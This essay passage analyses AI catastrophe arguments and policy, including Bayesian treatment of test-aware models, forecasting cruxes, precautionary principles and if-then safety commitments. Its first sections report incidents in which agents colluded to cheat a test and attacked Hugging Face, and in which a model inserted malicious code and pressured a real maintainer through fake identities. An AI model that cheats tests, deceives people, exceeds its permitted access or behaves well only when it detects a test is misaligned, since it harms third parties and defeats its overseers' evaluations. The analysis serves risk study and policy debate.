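METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found a way to leave one another messages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly about how to cheat, and some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They seem to have wanted to learn how the test was scored more than to steal answers. They already had a way to produce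 the right answers but wrongly expected the scoring system to check the method they had used.

The agents' written reasoning showed that they recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task. More than 90% of those that had been active on the message board for some hours joined in anyway. A forum copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, mentions one agent that decided not to take part because the activity was malicious.

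The incident is mainly evidence about the motive. Unlike the stories Thorstad criticized, it is a real case, at least on a small scale, of systems that understood what people wanted and did something else. It is also some evidence about the means, since many copies of a system worked together against the wishes of the people running them, as in Cold Takes' account of how AIs could defeat humanity.

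But the agents did everything METR describes in order to pass a test, so the incident doesn't show that they wanted anything after the test ended. METR had also agreed with OpenAI not to examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how the behavior arose in training. These questions matter most for arguing that such cheating could lead to catastrophe. The records were also so long that METR relied heavily on AI agents to read them, and it expects that those agents made mistakes it didn't catch.

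Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*, calls the attack "a total failure of alignment training". *OpenAI offers straight-laced postmortem* says OpenAI is wrong to see the problem as mostly prosaic. *V and V takes on OpenAI's long-horizon incidents*, a calmer reading by an engineer, argues that developers can test for many failures to follow instructions in the same way as for other system failures, by covering more kinds of situation and improving the system where it does poorly. It accepts that this wouldn't work against a model that was trying to defeat the testing.

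Barnett and colleagues had already listed "reward hacking", or cheating to get a better score, among the most plausible future risks, so the attack partly fits their view. It fits less well with their claim that models have become dramatically more controllable with each generation.

A rough calculation shows how far such an event might move someone. Suppose a person gives a 25% chance to the view that present training tends to produce agents that will break serious rules to reach a goal. If that view made an incident like this 40% likely by 2026, and the opposite view made it 10% likely, the person should now give the view a chance of

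(0.25 × 0.40) / (0.25 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.10) ≈ 57%.

That is a large change, but it concerns only one step. The person may still think such agents are very unlikely to want to disempower humanity, or to be able to.

### Fake accounts and a real maintainer

Later that month UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, had a similar problem in its testing. Its technical paper, which Simon Willison quotes on his weblog, reports 19 cases in 122 attempts where agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet. In the worst case, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to put malicious code into a real software project, then created fake identities to pressure its volunteer maintainer, who refused. Out-Law, a legal news service, reports that the institute had never before seen unprompted deception this severe against a real person in the real world.

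It was unclear at first whether the model had identified the person as real. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes its reasoning that the software-sharing site GitHub was probably "genuinely real". Yet the model seems to have classed the developers as part of the test. If so, its behavior was more like cheating in a game than attacking a stranger.

The institute's follow-up study in October, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, made that excuse less convincing. Researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. It attacked just as often. When they asked it separately, it often said such an attack would be harmful.

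This is direct evidence that a model's moral answers may not predict its behavior, which was the doubt about Thorstad's experiment with GPT-4o. The study therefore bears on the motive, specifically on whether knowing what is right is enough to guide what a system does.

The incident doesn't test the later steps of the argument. The model was trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge, and a single careful volunteer stopped it, which mildly supports the view that checkpoints will work. The institute had also turned off the usual protections against hacking and left internet access on. It asked people to interpret the incident with caution, partly because of how it had designed the test.

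Sceptics can therefore blame much of this on an artificial setup. Anthropic, which has an interest in its models looking safe, nevertheless called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Anthropic had earlier found four other incidents in which Claude reached the open internet during security tests. The testers in those incidents had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, so it had a much better reason to think nothing it did was real.

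### What if the model knows it's a test?

In the British replays, newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also wrote more often that they were being tested. So either Anthropic had made them better behaved, or they had become better at detecting tests, or both.

Drivers slow down when they see a speed camera. Someone who measures speed only beside cameras will conclude that nearly everyone obeys the limit. The measurements are accurate, but they don't show how people drive on the rest of the road.

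Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is a pretender, which behaves badly half the time when it thinks nobody is testing it and perfectly when it recognizes a test. A sincere model always behaves well. The model now passes ten tests:

| Share of tests that a pretender recognizes | Chance that a pretender passes all ten | Chance that the model is a pretender, given ten passes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.02% |
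| 90% | 60% | 13% |
| All | 100% | 20% |

The tests nearly eliminate the worry in the first row and are worthless in the last, although the model's behavior was identical in both. Researchers therefore need to know how often a model recognizes tests before they can judge how much a pass should reassure them. Adding more tests of the same kind won't help if the model recognizes them all.

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, goes further, saying that an apparent pass "may itself be evidence of deceptive alignment". In the example above it can't be, because a sincere model passes at least as often as a pretender. A pass would be a bad sign only if pretenders passed more often. A sincere but clumsy model might make mistakes that a careful pretender would avoid, but we would need separate evidence that this happens.

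Navaie also wants researchers to treat "this system is safe" as a conjecture that must survive severe attempts to refute it. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, none cited an independent check of its central claim. The sample is very small, but it suggests the demand for testable claims should apply to both sides.

UK AISI found that neither of two Claude models spontaneously sabotaged AI safety research, but it could not rule out that the models behaved differently because they knew they were being tested. Cotra points out that companies report good scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training made the models more aligned or taught them to do well on those tests.

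Bad behavior can also be less informative when a model knows it is being tested, since a model that thinks everything is a game may do things it wouldn't do to real people. So it mattered that the British researchers told the model its target was real. It would be better still to watch models in ordinary work, or to examine the calculations inside them, as Amodei hopes interpretability researchers will, because a model that was pretending would find it harder to prepare for either.

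### Low risk, mainly from limited ability

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. The argument consists of eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from some other kinds of misalignment. Anthropic also acknowledges that its models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

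METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that their own methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and based only on the company's internal version of the report.

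So the review is evidence about the means but leaves the motive open, and it doesn't help much in deciding between worried people and sceptics. Suppose a worried person thinks there is a 30% chance that a company's models would take over if they could, and a sceptic puts it at 1%. If both give models with this motive a one in a thousand chance of succeeding, the worried person puts the risk at 0.03% and the sceptic at 0.001%. Both could reasonably call the risk low. If later models have a 50% chance of succeeding, the two estimates of the risk rise to 15% and 0.5%.

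A sceptic can fairly say that anyone who thought the models of July 2026 were about to destroy the world was wrong. A worried reader can answer that AI companies are working hard to remove the main reason for reassurance.

They seem to be making progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) examined the danger from AI that speeds up AI research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. This finding bears on the antecedent, because faster research could bring superintelligence sooner, but it isn't evidence about what a superintelligence would want.

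### Looking for a crux

If worried people and sceptics can each explain the same evidence, it would help to know in advance what would change their minds. Forecasters call a question a crux if its answer would move people who disagree towards each other. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find cruxes by organizing an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to identify the source of their disagreement.

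The 22 participants included people worried about AI and sceptics. The worried participants were all experts in fields related to AI risk, and the sceptics were mostly "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The median worried participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.12%. They discussed the subject at length and looked for questions that events would settle by 2030. Neither group moved much towards the other.

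One of the best cruxes was whether an evaluator such as METR would report that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The institute calculated that settling this question would, on average, close about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of twenty.

The figure is small partly because the sceptics' initial estimates were so low. A sceptic who triples their estimate after a frightening discovery goes from 0.12% to 0.36%, which barely narrows a gap of 20 points. A crux could narrow the gap much more only if it greatly reassured worried people or raised sceptics' estimates by a much larger factor. Tripling an estimate is still a substantial change, so the percentage may understate how willing the sceptics are to change their minds.

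The two groups disagreed much less about the distant future. When the institute asked how likely AI was to cause severe harm over the next thousand years, including extinction or a collapse in population or well-being, the median sceptic said 30% and the median worried participant 40%. So the sceptics saw some danger in AI, but mostly doubted that anything so extreme would happen this century. A test in the next few years can show how fast the technology is moving, but little about what will happen over centuries.

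In 2024 the institute published "conditional trees", a method for finding better questions. An interviewer asks an expert which event in the next few years would most change their estimate of the danger. The interviewer then asks what the expert would want to know next if that event had happened. The answers form a tree, with a conditional probability on each branch. Interviews with 21 AI experts and three superforecasters produced 75 questions.

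Eight superforecasters then estimated how much the answers would change their probability of human extinction from AI by 2100. On average, the questions due to be settled by 2030 in the trees were nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting websites. This is good evidence that people can find better questions by asking for them directly. But eight forecasters is a very small sample, and they had to guess how events would change their minds, as Silver did when judging Trump's later stages.

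### Where the arguments part

In *Why They Disagree* (December 2025, revised September 2026), Koçak, Puranam and Truong looked for the source of disagreement in nearly 500 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast, without bringing anyone together. They used several language models to extract the arguments about AI and found 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. They then compared each optimistic argument with each pessimistic one to find the premises that conflicted.

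They divided premises into types, and counted only disagreements that didn't result from some other disagreement:

| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

About two thirds of the speakers' disagreements concerned causes or forecasts, and most of the rest concerned definitions. The speakers talked a great deal about present facts but seldom disagreed about them. Koçak and colleagues note that participants in the adversarial collaboration came to the same conclusion after months of work.

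They also found that about a third of the causal claims across all the podcast's AI topics were implicit, meaning the speaker relied on them without stating them. This gives some support to people who ask "how exactly?", because a listener can't check a cause that nobody has mentioned. The question applies to optimists too. One of their recurring arguments was that AI lacks the drives that would lead it to harm people, because engineers design it and it didn't evolve. The incidents of 2026 are evidence against a strong version of that claim, since agents that people had built deceived and attacked others without any evolved instinct to do so.

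The guests on one podcast are not a representative sample of experts. The study also compares arguments by people who may never have spoken to each other, and a conversation might have cleared up some of the conflicts. The language models may also have misread some arguments, although two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 they checked.

The paper's main example compares two AI researchers, the optimist Yann LeCun and the pessimist Roman Yampolskiy. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure. LeCun expects good AI systems to help contain bad ones, while Yampolskiy thinks there may be no second chance after a serious failure.

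People can gather evidence about the pace of improvement every year. Evidence about recovery from failures is harder to interpret. Hugging Face locked the agents out within days, and one volunteer stopped Claude Mythos 5, so both cases give LeCun limited support. But Yampolskiy also expects people to recover from small failures, and disagrees with LeCun only about a failure much larger than these.

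## How much should a conditional danger count in a decision?

LeCun and Yampolskiy may never agree about whether people could recover from a very large failure, but governments and companies have to decide what to do in the meantime. One answer is the cost-benefit analysis that Roache used in her reply to Nordmann, which multiplies each possible loss by its probability. For a conditional danger, that means multiplying the probability of the antecedent, the conditional probability of the disaster, and the size of the loss. If there is a 20% chance that someone builds superintelligence, and a 25% chance that it would then kill all eight billion people, the expected loss is

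0.20 × 0.25 × 8 billion = 400 million lives.

An unlikely "if" makes the answer smaller, but only in proportion.

A government can use this method without an exact probability. Imagine a treaty that would halve the danger but delay new medicines, at a cost of 100 million lives. If p is the total probability of disaster, the treaty saves more lives than it costs when

0.5 × p × 8 billion > 100 million,

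which means when p is above 2.5%. Someone who puts the danger at 5% and someone who puts it at 40% should both want the treaty, while someone who puts it at 1% should oppose it. A commenter on the newsletter of the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus recommends working out such thresholds first, because p(doom) matters only for the decisions that depend on it.

### Pascal's mugging

The same method gives strange advice when the probability is tiny and the loss is vast. An EA Forum article describes Yudkowsky's thought experiment, in which a mugger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people unless a passer-by gives him five dollars. The mugger is almost certainly lying, but if the passer-by sees one chance in a trillion that he isn't, a threat to kill a trillion trillion people makes the expected loss a trillion lives. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) turns the story into a dialogue.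 The victim, Pascal, thinks two happy days are always twice as good as one, so the mugger can outweigh any doubt by promising him more of them.

The name "Pascal's mugging" refers to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal happiness outweighs anything they might give up in this life. The wager depends on an infinite reward, but the mugger's numbers are finite, so refusing to multiply by infinity doesn't answer his argument.

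Some philosophers reply that the mugger's claim gets less believable as his number grows, perhaps fast enough to cancel the growth. Others say that keeping the money also has a tiny chance of saving a vast number of people, and that nobody has reason to think paying is the better bet. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* makes both replies harder to defend. Its mugger wants a free pint of beer, and he appeals to plausible facts about the distant future and realistic estimates of how everyday actions might affect humanity's survival, rather than to invented magical powers.

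People buy insurance against events much less likely than a 5% chance of disaster, so taking such a chance seriously is very different from giving in to the mugger's threat. One researcher may have only a minute chance of preventing the disaster, but EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* compares this to voting. A single vote hardly ever decides an election, yet most people don't consider voting a case of Pascal's mugging. In both cases, one person is very unlikely to change the outcome, but the outcome is quite likely to matter.

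Someone might concede that the probability of the danger is only one in a billion, then multiply it by the ten quadrillion people who might live in the future. The expected loss is still ten million lives. If they had said one in a trillion, it would have been ten thousand. No available evidence about AI can distinguish those two probabilities, so the decision would depend on a guess.

### Are the estimates good enough for a government?

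Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, make the same complaint about much larger figures. They say that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, nobody would act on it without asking for evidence. An insurer can justify the probability of a car crash with records of similar drivers. Astronomers can estimate how often a huge asteroid hits the Earth by combining records of thousands of small impacts with physics. Narayanan and Kapoor find neither comparable past cases nor a reliable theory for AI, so forecasters have only their own judgment.

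Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence is a 2022 forecasting tournament in which participants spent months trying to persuade each other. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, but a quarter of the experts said 12% or more and a quarter said 0.25% or less. The median forecasting specialist said 0.38%. When Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons, they found the sort of speculation anyone might offer about superintelligence.

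A good track record doesn't do much to support a forecast of AI catastrophe either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a perfect forecaster, and a rival who is just as good but never gives a probability below 1%. Under one common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably which of them was better. This is a good reason to distrust anyone who claims to tell one in a thousand from one in a million, but it is a weaker objection to figures like 10%. If a forecaster keeps giving 10% to events that almost never happen, fifty forecasts will usually expose the mistake, because if the forecasts were right, the chance that none of the fifty events happened would be only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But the fifty events would have to resemble AI catastrophe, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no events do.

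They also argue that governments in a liberal democracy cannot legitimately restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They would let forecasts inform less drastic policies, but they want governments not to restrict AI development and to choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible.

The first commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asks whether uncertainty also counts against their own position. They say that restrictions would probably *increase* existential risk, which is hard to know if nobody can estimate that risk. The commenter accepts that policies should help if the danger is small, but wants them to help if it is large too. *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting website Metaculus, adds that numbers make it possible to see who has been right about AI progress.

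The commenter is right. A government that turns down the treaty in the earlier example is acting as if the danger were below 2.5%. The argument about legitimacy has a similar gap, because people who live near a risky factory can reasonably object to the risk, just as its owner can object to being closed down. Narayanan and Kapoor have shown that a government shouldn't treat "3%" as a measurement, but it still has to make a judgment and may need a way to do so without a number.

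### Acting without a number

A precautionary principle is a rule for acting on a danger before anyone has proved it. In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson pointed out that any such rule has to specify three things: what harm counts, how much people must know about the link between the activity and the harm, and what they should then do. He called these the damage condition, the knowledge condition and the remedy. The versions that Boyer-Kassem quotes in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* show how much room this leaves:

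| Version | Damage | Knowledge | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration | Serious or irreversible damage to the environment | Less than full scientific certainty | Cost-effective prevention |
| Wingspread Statement | Harm to health or the environment | Cause and effect not fully established | Precautionary measures |
| A version from a recent philosophical study | Catastrophe | A scientifically plausible mechanism | Phasing out the activity or significantly restricting it |

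People who ask "how exactly?" about AI would prefer the last version, since it requires a mechanism. But its remedy is the most drastic, so a merely plausible mechanism could be enough to justify phasing out a technology.

Manson was most critical of rules that ban anything that might possibly cause a catastrophe. The ban itself might cause one too. For example, a ban on advanced AI could leave people without a vaccine in a terrible pandemic, so the rule would forbid both the technology and the ban. He compared this to an old objection to Pascal's wager, that another god might punish people for believing in the first one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* lists the inability to guide decisions among the main objections to such rules, along with redundancy and irrationality.

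A workable precautionary rule has to ignore some possibilities. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* observes that most defenders of the principle accept some trade-offs between catastrophic risks and ordinary benefits. They then seem to need a threshold below which a risk, or a difference between two risks, is too small to count, and applying that threshold requires at least a rough estimate of probability.

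### Shue's conditions

The philosopher Henry Shue proposed a threshold that requires knowledge of a mechanism instead of a number. Shue (2015), in *Uncertainty as the Reason for Action*, argues that people must act promptly against a danger if:

- the possible loss is massive;
- the loss is likely enough, because people understand the mechanism well and the conditions for it are accumulating;
- prevention would not cost too much.

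Shue, writing about climate change, insists that an unknown probability is not the same as a small one, so people shouldn't feel reassured just because nobody has calculated it. But he also wants to avoid worrying about every conceivable disaster, and calls the condition about likelihood an "anti-paranoia requirement".

His further reason not to wait is that the last chance to prevent a disaster can pass long before the disaster itself, and before most people have noticed. In 2007, for example, the UN's climate panel thought the West Antarctic Ice Sheet was unlikely to collapse this century. By 2014, researchers had evidence that its collapse was already irreversible, although it would probably take two or three hundred years.

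Worried people and sceptics agree that the end of humanity would be a massive loss. They could also agree that some conditions for it are accumulating. AI agents work longer without supervision than they did a few years ago, and they do more of the research that produces the next systems. A sceptic like Narayanan would add that a system also needs permission and access to do harm, and institutions can refuse both. The evidence that the conditions for danger are accumulating is therefore less one-sided than the evidence that carbon dioxide is.

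The main disagreement would be about whether people understand the mechanism well. Scientists know how warm water melts ice and have evidence that ice sheets collapsed in the distant past. Nobody has seen an AI system disempower a society, and no theory predicts from a system's training whether it would want to. The incidents of July 2026 showed agents breaking serious rules to reach a goal, which is part of a motive, but didn't show the steps from there to a takeover. By Shue's standard, a takeover by AI doesn't qualify yet. A terrorist using AI to make a disease comes closer, because biologists understand how diseases kill and the motive is human.

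A danger that fails the test may still be unsafe to wait on. Shue says his conditions are *sufficient* for a duty to act, but he doesn't say they are necessary. A patient with a high fever and a stiff neck should go to hospital at once, but that doesn't mean everyone without those symptoms can stay at home. A danger that meets only some of the conditions might still justify action if preventing it requires little sacrifice. This weaker standard could justify outside testing of AI models even if it could not justify a global ban.

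### One pathway or all of them?

Shue also explains how to prevent something without knowing everything that could cause it. Suppose a man never punches anyone unless they suggest he is getting fat. His friends can avoid a punch by never mentioning his weight, even if they don't know whether his mood matters or whether his girlfriend has to be listening. Shue thinks carbon emissions play the same role in melting ice, thawing permafrost and disrupted ocean currents as comments about the man's weight do in his punches. Stopping the emissions should help with all three, even if scientists can't say exactly what would set each one off.

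A treaty against superintelligence rests on this logic, which Dubber and Lazar overlook when they demand specific accounts. A general measure isn't always the better choice, but it can be. Suppose the total risk from AI is 5%, and an engineered disease accounts for one percentage point of that. A specific measure, perhaps better screening of DNA orders, would block this pathway completely and leave a risk of 4%. A general measure, such as delaying the most capable systems while safety research catches up, would halve the risk from every pathway and leave 2.5%.

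If the two measures cost the same and a government can afford only one, it should choose the general one. It can make that choice without knowing more about how the other disasters would happen. If it can afford both, adopting them reduces the risk to 2%.

The choice changes if the disease turns out to account for more than half of the total. Suppose experts aren't sure how the danger is divided. They think there is a one in five chance that disease is the only serious pathway, and otherwise it contributes nothing. On average it still accounts for a fifth of the risk, so without more information the government should still choose the general measure and accept 2.5%. But if researchers could first find out which view is right, the government would screen DNA in the one case and delay AI in the other. The average remaining risk would be

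(0.2 × 0%) + (0.8 × 2.5%) = 2%.

Knowing the mechanism would be worth half a percentage point, a tenth of the whole danger.

Cost could also change the choice. If screening costs a tenth as much as delay, it removes four times as much risk per dollar, and a government with little money or political support should begin with screening. The choice could also depend on whether an AI could switch to another weapon. If it could do so half the time, as in the earlier example, screening would reduce the risk only to 4.5%.

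The third is whether the general measure would really halve the risk, which is a claim about causes. Delay helps only if researchers use the time to learn something that makes later systems safer. If there is a 30% chance that delay would work as described and a 70% chance that it would achieve nothing, it removes 0.75 points on average, less than the one point that screening removes. Delay would need a 40% chance of working to match screening. So supporters of a general measure still have to explain how it would prevent disasters, even if they don't have to explain how every disaster would happen.

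### How much evidence should a rule require?

In 2025, researchers debated this question under the name "evidence-based AI policy". Rishi Bommasani and 19 colleagues, including Narayanan, wrote in the journal *Science* that AI policy should rest on scientific evidence and help produce it. For example, governments could shield outside testers of AI models from legal threats and track harms after a model's release. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) suggests that one of the field's largest conferences could help establish what scientists agree on.

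Earlier that year, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warned in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that demanding strong evidence can lead governments to neglect the risks that are hardest to study. Tobacco and oil companies once used such demands to delay regulation. Casper and colleagues cite an article from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz titled *Base AI policy on evidence, not existential angst*. They want governments to start with rules that uncover evidence, and propose 15 goals for such rules.

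The two groups agree more than their papers' titles suggest, since both want governments to make companies reveal more. They differ mainly about what to do while the evidence is incomplete. The comparison with tobacco only partly supports Casper and colleagues' view. By the 1960s there was very good evidence that smoking caused cancer, and the companies were trying to make people doubt it. Nobody has comparable evidence that AI will escape human control. A better reason for their view is that AI companies hold much of the relevant evidence and have little incentive to publish it, so a rule of waiting for evidence rewards them for keeping quiet.

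Some of the evidence may also not exist until it is too late. A commenter on a forum copy of Zvi Mowshowitz's reply to Amodei gives the example of the story AI 2027, in which one generation of AI is mostly aligned and the next is not. No one can find the second generation's misalignment before that generation exists. Companies could look for weaker signs in earlier systems, but a government that insisted on direct proof would have to let companies build the dangerous system first.

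### If-then commitments

In 2024 Holden Karnofsky, then at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, described a compromise called an if-then commitment, which is a promise to take a stated precaution if an AI system reaches a stated capability. For instance, if a model could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must make sure users can't easily get that help. If the developer can't do this in time, it must delay the model.

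The promise is appealing because people can accept it without agreeing about P(A), as long as they agree about what would be dangerous and how to recognize it. It requires almost nothing for now of someone who thinks the capability is thirty years away, and it gives someone who expects the capability next year a precaution in time. This works best where people understand the harm, as they do with biological weapons. A commitment about loss of control is harder to write when nobody knows which capability would make that likely.

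A sensible if-then commitment also takes effect at an early warning sign, well before a model has the capability that people fear. If a skill doubles every three months and the developer tests for it every six, a model could be four times as good at it from one test to the next.

Anthropic published a safety framework based on this idea in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon had their own. The best example of one working is from May 2025, when Anthropic couldn't rule out that its new model Claude Opus 4 would help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. It therefore introduced the stricter protections its policy required, even though it hadn't shown that the model was dangerous.

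The rest of the record is less encouraging. In April 2025 OpenAI said it could relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training, even if rivals did not, whenever its safeguards fell behind. In its November review, METR also suggested that the company's July models might already have passed one of its early-warning thresholds. A company can rewrite a commitment it wrote itself, and it is most tempted to do so when the "if" comes true, because the promise then becomes hard to keep.

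Laws could make such promises harder to abandon. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, finds that safety frameworks are one of four requirements that keep appearing in American and foreign legislation. Anthropic's legislative proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would add regular risk reports and independent evaluators to what California and New York already require. But publishing a framework is much easier than stopping a profitable model, and a law that requires only publication lets the company decide whether to act as promised once the framework's conditions are met.

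### Amodei changes his mind

In January 2026, Amodei wrote that much stronger government action would require "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger", and enough detail about the danger to write rules that might prevent it. Until then, he wanted laws that made companies disclose their safety practices. He said that a credible risk was enough for Anthropic to accept significant costs, but that a law imposes costs on people who doubt the risk and may be right. He also feared that badly aimed rules would waste time and provoke a backlash. Frazier (2026), writing for the legal website Lawfare, thought these principles could lead to more reasoned and evidence-driven policy.

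By June, Amodei had decided that "the risks are clearly here". In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he pointed mainly to Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose hacking ability he thought could endanger banks and infrastructure. He proposed treating the most capable models like aircraft, with compulsory tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Under his proposal, a government could block a model that failed.

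In September, Amodei (2026) went further and called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons: AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, no better aligned, could take over much of the internet's computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is a conditional argument with a fairly specific mechanism, motivated by a real incident. But the damage he describes falls far short of extinction, and he says only that it would grow from there.

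He also explained why he had seen little point in a pause in 2023. The models of that time couldn't deceive anyone very well or act coherently in the world, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought an extra year or two of research could now greatly reduce the risk. Supporters of a general measure should give this sort of explanation, because it describes how delay would help.

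At the end of November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for legislation, while still rejecting a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describe them:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they begin training a frontier model or using one internally, and would report serious incidents.
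- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and the government could block both releases and internal training.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee.
- Companies would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.
- Companies could not train or deploy models above certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

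The last principle is an if-then commitment that a company couldn't rewrite. The waiting period is the kind of general measure Shue recommends, because it would slow every pathway that depends on AI improving AI, whatever the system did afterwards.

Amodei has been reasonably consistent, because he said in January that stronger evidence would justify stronger rules. But he didn't say what evidence would be enough, so nobody can check whether the summer's events met his standard or whether he lowered it. He could have avoided this by making an if-then commitment about his own views.

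Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a chilly reception for the proposals outside Anthropic. A political scientist Stanton interviewed expects the Trump administration to veto any such law. Anthropic has adopted some measures on its own. Parekh reports that it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, stopped general releases of new frontier models until it has better tools for detecting misuse, and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to make later ones more capable. Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days for the law.

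Häggström (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that the 14 days are almost too little to discuss. He had earlier compared AI companies to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's first plan to slowing down to 50 km/h. He now thinks 85 km/h would have been a fairer comparison, and says the driver needs to stop.

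Häggström assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of AI separate the start of runaway self-improvement from dangerous capabilities. A 14-day wait for each generation would add up to 12 weeks, far less than the year or two that Amodei said would greatly reduce the risk. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months, which is within Amodei's range. The actual delay would probably be shorter, because a company could keep using its previous model for research during each wait.
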